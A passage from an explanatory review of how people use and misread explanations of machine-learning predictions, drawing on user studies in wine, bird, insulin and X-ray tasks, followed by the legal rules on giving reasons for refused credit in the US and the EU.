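| Fixed factors | Picks a few factors that seem to matter in general and ignores the rest |
| Largest factors in this case | Recalls earlier cases with similar values on the factors that have the longest bars |
| Adding up | Weighs the total for one answer against the total for the other |
| Bar patterns | Looks for patterns in the bars and ignores the factors' values |

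One student misread the display, deciding that a wine was type 1 whenever vinegar taint had a longer bar than alcohol, although a factor's importance depends partly on its value. All the students who saw signed contributions settled on adding them up, sometimes just by counting the bars of each colour.

The researchers then had 335 people online guess a model's answers about wine, income or forest cover, with and without the explanation on the screen. To infer each person's strategy, they wrote the strategies as small programs with an imperfect memory. When a program relies on remembered cases, each one gets a weight of

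weight = e^(−α × distance) / √(time since the case)

where α is how sharply the person distinguishes similar cases from different ones. A case seen four times as long ago counts half as much. The chance of guessing a label is that label's share of the total weight.

When participants saw signed contributions, adding up was the only one of the four strategies that fitted anyone. When they saw importance alone, adding up fitted 37–39% of sessions, depending on the dataset, while fixed factors fitted 22–35%, the largest factors 18–37% and bar patterns 3–7%. Of the four strategies, adding up gave the most correct guesses. The breakdown excludes about 14% of participants, for whom random guessing was the best fit.

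That success is little evidence of whether people would notice a fault. Signed contributions add up to the model's answer by design, so a person can get the answer right without asking why any factor has the bar it does. Shuffling the bars among the factors would not change the total. People who relied on fixed factors ignored the explanation, so they could learn nothing from it, whether it was true or false.

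Removing the explanation is a better test of what people have learned. Among people who had practised with signed contributions, guesses still fitted a strategy of adding up contributions in only 32–65% of sessions, and in the rest they fitted a strategy of relying on fixed factors. But these people generally still guessed better than those who had never seen an explanation, so they had learned something about the model.

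The evidence for the programs is mixed. The reported fit, converted into probabilities, means that the programs typically gave a person's actual answer a 73% chance with signed contributions, 68% with importance and 63% with no explanation. The best standard machine-learning models gave it 65%, 55% and 56%. Flexible programs fit better partly because they have more settings to adjust, so Rawshan and colleagues also report the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra settings and is better when lower. Their programs scored slightly better on this measure with importance (25.8 against 27.0) and with no explanation (26.0 against 26.7). With signed contributions, a small neural network scored clearly better (21.3 against 25.7), although the paper marks its own programs' figure as the best.

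The simulated people's accuracy also closely matched the real participants' across conditions in the income task (r = 0.95), partly because the researchers had used the same participants' answers to set up the simulated people.

### Pictures of the wrong bird

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) had 136 people name the bird species in 12 photographs, first alone and then with a model's answer and an explanation. Some explanations visibly contradicted the answer. Based on a short test, 83 participants counted as experts and 53 as non-experts. Some participants saw a sentence describing the bird's features, and others saw the three most similar pictures from the training data, without species names.

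The researchers called the pictures "correct" if all three showed the species the model had named, even when the model was wrong. They called them "incorrect" if at least two showed some other species. These labels measure agreement with the prediction, not fidelity to the model. For example, the model mistook a Tennessee Warbler for an Orange-crowned Warbler, and the three most similar pictures all showed Tennessee Warblers. The study counted that explanation as incorrect, even though the pictures showed the right species.

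Three matching pictures of the wrong species were persuasive even to experts who had first named the bird correctly. When the model contradicted them, these experts kept their answer 57% of the time if the pictures disagreed with the model, but only 29% of the time if the pictures agreed with it.

Mismatched pictures also made people less likely to accept good advice. When the model was right and the participant had been wrong, non-experts switched to the model's answer 26 percentage points less often if the pictures did not match (p = 0.01). Experts switched 16 points less often (p = 0.10). Factual errors in the sentences, such as giving a Cerulean Warbler a grey head, made no significant difference in the same comparisons.

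So people noticed when the pictures clashed with the model's answer, and doubted the answer because of it. In this experiment, a clash didn't make the answer any more likely to be wrong, because the researchers had paired matching and mismatched explanations equally often with right and wrong answers. Chen and colleagues' participants, who guessed people's income and occupation, had a better warning in the model's mistakes on similar people, because the model was more likely to be wrong about a new person when it had made those mistakes.

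Experts working with the model named 57% of the birds when they had sentences and 55% when they had pictures, up from 48% and 46% alone. Both results beat the model's 50%, but only because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of birds that the model got right and wrong. The model was right about 86% of the birds in the set they chose from. Non-experts rose from 6–8% alone to 43–46% with the model, less than the 50% they would have scored by copying its answers.

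### Shuffled reasons for a dose of insulin

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a false explanation more directly. Eight clinicians in China chose insulin doses for 40 patients, first on their own, then with a model's recommended dose, and finally with that dose and the factors behind it. The researchers measured error against doses chosen by three specialists.

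| | Alone | With dose | With dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Showing the explanation with the dose raised confidence significantly more than showing the dose alone, but the further gain in accuracy was not significant. Everyone completed the rounds in the same order, at least a week apart, so practice may account for some of both gains.

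For another ten cases, He and colleagues shuffled the contributions among the factors and asked experts to check that none of the resulting explanations was medically plausible. The clinicians were not told, and saw the model's real dose with nonsensical reasons. These explanations improved a combined score of accuracy and confidence by less, and in some cases lowered it, especially for the four junior doctors.

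This shows that the content of the explanation mattered, but not whether the clinicians were fooled, because two opposite reactions could have produced the same result. A junior doctor might have believed the false reasons and adjusted the dose to suit them, or she might have seen that they made no sense and lost confidence in a good recommendation. Either reaction would have lowered her score. The study did not test which happened, and with ten cases and eight clinicians it would have been hard to tell.

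The unshuffled explanations raise a different concern, because the researchers added medical rules to the calculation of the contributions to make the explanations more sensible. In one case, a lower dose had been followed by higher blood sugar. The original explanation showed this as having a negative effect on the next dose, which contradicts medical knowledge, and the final version made the effect positive. The overlap between the factors experts chose as most influential and the explanation's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%.

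But the rules changed the explanation, not the model that recommends the dose. If the original explanation was an artefact of the method, the rules corrected it, but if the model had actually learned the relation backwards, they hid the fault from the people best placed to recognise it. Agreement with experts can't distinguish these cases, because it measures whether the explanation matches what a good doctor would consider, and a faulty model may use other information.

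### Heat maps on the wrong part of an X-ray

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians notice a fault in a model when an explanation reveals it. The study recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

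Each clinician saw two cases without a model's predictions, then six with them. Three of the six had predictions from a standard model, and three had predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction.

| Change from 73.0% accuracy without a model | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
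|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of age unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density. The heat map accurately showed the basis for the prediction, and a clinician who understood it had good reason to ignore the prediction.

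Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought these explanations were obvious and expected participants to notice them. On average, the heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, with a 95% interval from a further loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. A modest benefit is possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without a model. The biased predictions reduced accuracy mostly by leading clinicians to diagnose conditions that patients did not have.

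The study doesn't show where the clinicians' reasoning went wrong. To benefit, they had to look at the heat map, see that the highlighted area was irrelevant, and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. Some may have seen that the area was irrelevant but blamed the heat map instead of the prediction. Others may have barely looked, like many participants in Spillner and colleagues' experiment. The participants were also younger than average and took the survey online. Clinicians with a real patient might take more care or have less time.

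### When two methods name different factors

Asking for a second explanation may not help users catch a false one. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, after interviews with data scientists about what they would count as a disagreement. The methods often disagreed, and the data scientists had no principled way to decide which to believe.

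Two methods can disagree without either being false. Suppose a hospital model adds 2.0 to the log-odds of deterioration when a patient's blood oxygen is below 92%, and 0.02 for each heartbeat per minute. A patient has an oxygen level of 85% and a heart rate of 110, where typical values are 97% and 85. One method replaces each value with the typical one and records how far the prediction falls:

- oxygen: 2.0
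- heart rate: 0.02 × (110 − 85) = 0.5

Another method makes a small change to each value and measures how much the prediction changes. Raising oxygen from 85% to 86% has no effect because both are below 92%, so oxygen scores zero and heart rate comes first. Both lists describe the model correctly. The first shows what sets this patient apart from a typical one, and the second shows which small changes would alter the prediction. A nurse who sees only "top factor: heart rate" can't tell which of these the list shows, and may overlook the low oxygen.

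*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with developers able to adjust how much. This would spare users some confusion, but it would also remove disagreements that might have warned them of a problem. Two methods can also agree and both be wrong about the model.

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about conflicting explanations. The clinicians looked at a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates and shows the top three factors from each of two explanation methods. For one of two patients, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but the second method didn't list that vital sign. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked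 it differently.

The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much, as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient either way, and 12 of the 14 spoke of using explanations as a prompt to do that. Three pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A few thought ambiguous factors could confuse them, and one senior doctor said that information out of context might "make me less certain".

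This is a sensible response to an alert that only sends someone to the bedside, because clinicians can rely on the examination instead of the explanation. It would work less well for a decision that relies on the score. Both alerts in the interviews were correct, so the interviews can't show what clinicians would do if the methods disagreed about a wrong alert.

Several clinicians judged an explanation by whether it matched their own thinking. One preferred a method because it "fits with my ground truth". That may be a reasonable way to choose if the model is sound. But an explanation of a faulty model may be false even though it sounds medically right, and a strange explanation may be the only sign of the fault.

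### Whether training or a second look would help

People might do better with training, or if they formed their own view before looking at the model. Some evidence supports this. The bird experts gave their own answer first and rejected bad advice much more often than non-experts did. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments with apartment-price models, people who had estimated the price beforehand were no longer worse at handling unusual apartments when they could see the model's weights.

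But knowledge of the subject mainly helps users notice wrong predictions. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could see the X-ray and the patient's history and still became less accurate. The bird experts became much easier to mislead when the pictures supported the model's mistake.

In Baer and colleagues' experiment, practice with feedback did not make up for misplaced explanations, at least within 20 lines. The group with fully correct heat maps was reliably above chance by the seventh practice line, but the other groups never got clearly above it during practice. Rawshan and colleagues suggest tutorials that teach the better strategies and warn against common misreadings, but have not tested such tutorials. In *The Hospitalist*, Suman Pal, a hospital physician who was not involved in Jabbour and colleagues' study, also called for research on training clinicians to recognise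 what these tools can and cannot do. None of these experiments trained people on examples of false explanations and then tested whether they could notice new ones.

Developers can look for faults more easily because they can examine thousands of predictions before anyone has to act on one. They can notice that a priest's visit ranks near the top for hundreds of patients, which is easy to miss when looking at one patient's list of top factors. Jabbour recommends checking a model this way before a hospital starts using it.

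A user who doubts a single explanation can sometimes test it by changing an input and running the model again, as the sandbox in Colorado allowed. If the list includes length of stay as a factor that raised the risk, entering a shorter stay should lower the risk. But she has to choose the change carefully. For the patient with an oxygen level of 85%, changing it to 86% would suggest that oxygen doesn't matter, even though changing it to 97% would show that it matters more than anything else on the list.

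## The reasons given to people refused credit

Unlike loan officers, social workers and doctors, who use scores to judge other people's cases, an applicant who has just been refused a loan has to decide what to do about her own. She can dispute a mistake in her file, but she needs to know what data the lender used. She can apply to another lender, and it helps to know how narrowly she missed when judging whether that is worth a try. Or she can change something and try again, for which she needs to know which change would be enough.

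People who are refused credit usually get most of their explanation from a letter that gives a few reasons. In the United States, the law largely determines what the lender puts in the letter.

### What a US lender must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending. Section 701(d), as the Federal Reserve Board (2011) summarised it, also requires a lender that refuses credit either to give its reasons without being asked or to tell the applicant that she has a right to them. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explains them in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender has 30 days after an application is complete to notify the applicant of its decision.

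The reasons a US lender gives for refusing credit must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. Under the regulation, as quoted in a post on the BankersOnline forum, it isn't enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The lender therefore can't explain a refusal with a score alone.

The lender also has to name the factors it actually used, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB gives the age of an applicant's car as an example. If the applicant failed at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If she passed that stage but an officer then refused her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score fell in a grey band and an officer made the final decision, the lender has to give reasons from both the score and the officer's review.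 A lender that had enough data to decide can't give an incomplete application as the reason.

The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", and most people could guess that the period was too short. A reason such as "number of accounts" is harder to interpret, because the applicant might have too few accounts to show a track record or so many that she looks overstretched, and these problems have opposite remedies.

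The regulation does not set a number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. It cites no test of this. A short list makes sense for a reader who could not pick out the important lines among thirty. But for the loan applicant in the opening example, a letter with four reasons would list two large factors beside two that hardly mattered, without showing which were which. It would also leave out eighteen more small factors that together counted for more than either large one.

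The same letter may contain a second list, of factors that lowered her credit score. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used the score in refusing her must disclose it and up to four key factors. The lender may have to add a fifth if the number of inquiries, which are requests to see her credit report, was a key factor. These factors explain the credit score, not the lender's decision, and the CFPB warns that listing them does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal.

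Suppose heavy card use lowered an applicant's credit score, but the lender refused her because the loan was too large for her income. Card use would appear in the list of factors that lowered her score, and income in the list of reasons for the refusal. If she confused the two lists and paid down her cards, she would raise her score, but the reason for the refusal would remain.

If a report from an outside company contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name that company, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The article adds that when a lender has reviewed an applicant's rental history, her rights depend on how the lender obtained it. An applicant who knows only that "rental history" counted against her does not know whose records to check.

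### Two lawful lists for one refusal

Suppose the applicant tries a second lender, which uses a scorecard. Each factor earns her points. The lender accepts anyone with at least 60, and she gets 45.

The CFPB's commentary describes two ways to pick the principal reasons. The lender can compare her points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the cut-off. Either way, the factors on which she falls furthest below the average become the reasons. With invented numbers:

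| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | She is short by | Average just above the cut-off | She is short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 20 | 35 | **15** | 24 | 4 |
| Account age | 15 | 25 | 10 | 26 | **11** |
| Inquiries | 10 | 18 | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 45 | 78 | 33 | 62 | 17 |

Her biggest problem is card use when she is compared with all applicants. Applicants who were only just accepted also use their cards heavily but have had them for longer, so compared with them, her biggest problem is the age of her accounts. As with factor contributions, the result depends on the baseline even when the scorecard is the same, and here the rules let the lender choose the baseline.

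The comparison with people who were only just accepted gives worse guidance in this case, though it sounds more useful to someone who wants to be accepted. The applicant can only wait for her accounts to get older, and even with 26 points for account age her total would be 56, so the lender would refuse her again. Raising her points for card use to the overall average of 35 would bring her total to exactly 60, which is enough to be accepted. The list that starts with card use therefore points to a change that would work, but only by luck, since neither method calculates what she needs to reach the cut-off.

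With only three factors, a lender would probably list all of them, and the two letters would differ only in the order of the reasons. The commentary doesn't require lenders to rank the reasons, so the applicant couldn't reliably infer anything from that order. The choice of baseline matters more on a scorecard with twenty factors, where it can determine which four reasons she sees.

Both methods also assume that each factor adds its own points to the score. In a model where two factors have a joint effect, no such points exist, and the lender first has to divide that effect between the factors, for example with Shapley values. The CFPB accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either method it describes. This standard is loose, because the two methods can disagree, and it is hard to apply to a model that has no points to compare.

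### What has changed since 2022

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if the model is too complicated for them to understand.

A year later, the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed the sample forms in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons. Ticking a box is enough only if that reason is specific and was a principal reason for the decision. The circular also called for more detail about unusual data. For instance, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases would probably have to write more than "purchasing history".

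Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) objected in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the second circular contradicted existing law and created uncertainty instead of resolving it. The circular is in at least some tension with the commentary, which lets a lender name a factor without describing how it affected the decision.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The law firm Krieg DeVault reports that the agency's policy was to withdraw even lawful guidance and reissue it only where necessary to reduce the burden of compliance. The Act, the regulation and the commentary still apply, so the withdrawal doesn't mean that lenders may now use models they can't explain. But applicants have lost a public statement of how the regulator would apply these rules to complex models.

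The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes, and the duty to give reasons is not among them. The new rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, restricts special credit programmes run for profit, and removes the regulation's support for disparate-impact claims, which challenge a policy because it harms a protected group more than others, regardless of the lender's intent.

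That last change may affect how an applicant can use a reason. Suppose the letter lists the age of her car, and she suspects that this factor mostly excludes people of her ethnic group. The reason could still help her show that the lender discriminated on purpose, but she can no longer rely on the regulation for a claim based on the effect alone.

Colorado will soon require more than the federal rules do. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show a customer all the data that AI used to deny her a loan, and give her a way to correct errors. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state has since adopted detailed rules, which also cover loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a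 company can decline a customer's request for a human to review the decision.

Seeing the data matters because a reason can sound right and still rest on a mistake. If the letter lists "late payments", an applicant who was late once may accept it and never learn that her file shows four. If the letter listed "Late payments: 4", she would see the error. In the opening example, correcting four late payments to one would cut the estimated chance of default from 55% to 33%.

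### A refused phone contract in Austria

European law starts from people's right to see their own data. The leading case on credit scores is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring firm, had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy.

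The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. After a woman was refused a €10 contract, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and gave her a score that showed her credit standing to be very good. A Viennese court noticed that such a score could hardly be the basis for the refusal, and there were clear signs that the explanation she had received was false.

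An expert appointed by that court drew up a list of what she should get:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received on each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value

The expert also proposed giving her a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the firm had described its method truthfully. It is unusual to use other people's cases to check an explanation instead of to judge her own prospects.

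The Court of Justice agreed that she had a right to an explanation. The firm has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The Court reasoned that people have a right to contest a decision that software made alone, and they can't do that effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

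The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that it could be appropriate to tell applicants how far different data would have changed the result. A lender using the second scorecard might write: "If you had been using less than 30% of your card limit, you would have had 60 points and we would have accepted you." This tells the applicant which way her card use needed to change and by how much, which a US letter listing only "card use" does not. The Court did not say that this is the only appropriate explanation, so firms may be able to comply in other ways.

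A firm that wants to withhold information from an applicant to protect trade secrets or other people's data has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. This partly addresses the problem of false explanations, because the authority or court can compare the firm's explanation with the underlying information.

### What Article 86 adds

The right in the Austrian case covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court read this broadly in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a score can itself count as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender whose officers actually weigh the score against the rest of the file could still fall outside the rule.

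Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover such cases. It gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision rests on the output of certain high-risk systems and significantly affects the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even when a human was involved, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting fraud, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope explains. Whoever uses the system to make the decision must provide the explanation, which in the opening example would be the lender.

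Article 86 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The European Union published amendments in July 2026 that postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems but did not change Article 86. The law firm Steptoe confirms that obligations the amendments don't address keep their original dates.

However, the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk. These rules apply to credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III only from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A lender could argue that no scoring system is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 would not yet apply to any of them. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already lists credit scoring.

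The amended Article 111 may weaken the right for longer. Under it, the Act covers high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed date only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would let a private lender keep using today's scoring model for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR right from the Austrian case does not depend on any of these dates.

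### Reasons that don't tell people what to do

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that an applicant who gets an accurate list of reasons may still not know what to do. They consider US-style reasons together with explanations of what would have changed the decision, because both mention only a few factors. Both are useful as advice only if several assumptions hold, which they often don't.

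One assumption is that a change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do. Nobody can undo a late payment or make an account older overnight. Other factors can change in several ways, with different results. The applicant could reduce her card use from 80% to 40% of her limit by paying off half of what she owes, or by opening a second card with the same limit. On the second lender's scorecard, either step might earn her 8 points for card use. But with the new card she could also lose 5 points for account age and 4 for the extra inquiry, leaving her with 44 points, one fewer than before.

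Acting on a listed reason can also worsen a factor that the letter left out because it counted in the applicant's favour. Suppose a lender lists low income as a reason, and the applicant moves to a better-paid job. The first lender's model lowered her estimated risk because she had spent ten years in her old job. Starting again at zero years would raise her log-odds of default by 1.0 and her estimated risk from 55% to 77%, unless her higher income made up for it.

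Barocas and colleagues also point out that a change made to get a loan can affect the rest of a person's life. Working a second job might satisfy a lender but leave a parent with no time for her children. An explanation based only on the model's factors leaves out such effects.

Software that looks for the "easiest" change has to compare unlike things, such as paying off $4,000 and waiting two years. It can do this by measuring each change against how much that factor varies among past applicants, much as a similar-cases search puts age and income on one scale. But that variation doesn't show how hard the change is for this applicant. Someone with savings could pay the $4,000 tomorrow, while someone without savings might find it easier to wait.

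The remaining assumptions concern the model. It has to stay the same while the applicant makes the change, but the lender may replace it before she reapplies. If a change helps, more of it has to help too, although some models might favour light card use over none at all. The outcome also has to be yes or no, but a change that barely gets her accepted may leave her with a loan at a rate she can't afford.

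A list of reasons also doesn't show whether fixing the listed problems would be enough to get the loan. Suppose, as before, that the first lender refuses anyone whose chance of default is above one in six. If the applicant paid off her cards, her card use would fall from 80% to zero and her log-odds by 1.6. Her estimated risk would drop from 55% to 20%, and the lender would still refuse her. If one late payment also dropped off her record, her risk would be 15%, and she would get the loan. She would need both changes, which an ordinary list of principal reasons wouldn't show.

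Better advice would require the lender to know more about her, including her savings, her job prospects and her family. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because explanations are supposed to let people decide for themselves what to do, but the more a lender tailors them, the more it has to collect private information and judge for her what she can reasonably change. The lender also gains power by choosing among several true explanations, as with the two lists from one scorecard, and it might choose the one that suits its own business. Giving everyone a full set of options would reduce that power but also reveal more of a model the lender wants to keep secret.

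A list of reasons can be useful to an applicant even if she shouldn't treat it as a plan of action. A reason she can't change may reveal a mistake in her file or a factor the lender should not be using. It can also save her from wasting money on a change that wouldn't have helped. If the reason is "account age", for example, she could wait or try a lender that gives it less weight. But even a change that improves her score may not make her more likely to repay.

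### How people react to an explanation of their own case

Most of the experiments in the earlier sections put participants in the decision-maker's position. Reuben Binns and colleagues studied the perspective of the person affected in *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage* (2018). In three experiments, participants read about automated decisions, such as loan refusals, and judged how just they were. The styles of explanation included how much each factor had counted, what change would have altered the decision, and a similar past case.

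The style of explanation mattered mainly when the same person saw several styles. When people saw only one, differences between the situations hid any effect of the explanation. Binns and colleagues concluded that there may be no single best way to explain such decisions. Real applicants normally get one letter in one style, so the comparisons that produced clear differences are the least like their situation.

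The experiments measured whether people thought a decision was just, not whether they understood it. Someone may consider a refusal fair but misunderstand the reason and pay down the wrong debt. The kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested may also be harder to understand than it sounds, since Cau and Spano's participants had more trouble with altered applications than with factor lists. But they were judging strangers' loans, and an applicant who knows her own finances might find "if you had owed less" easier to understand.

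Researchers could test this directly by giving people a refusal letter about a realistic file and asking what they would do next. They could then apply each person's chosen changes to the file, including any side effects, and run the model again to see who would get the loan.
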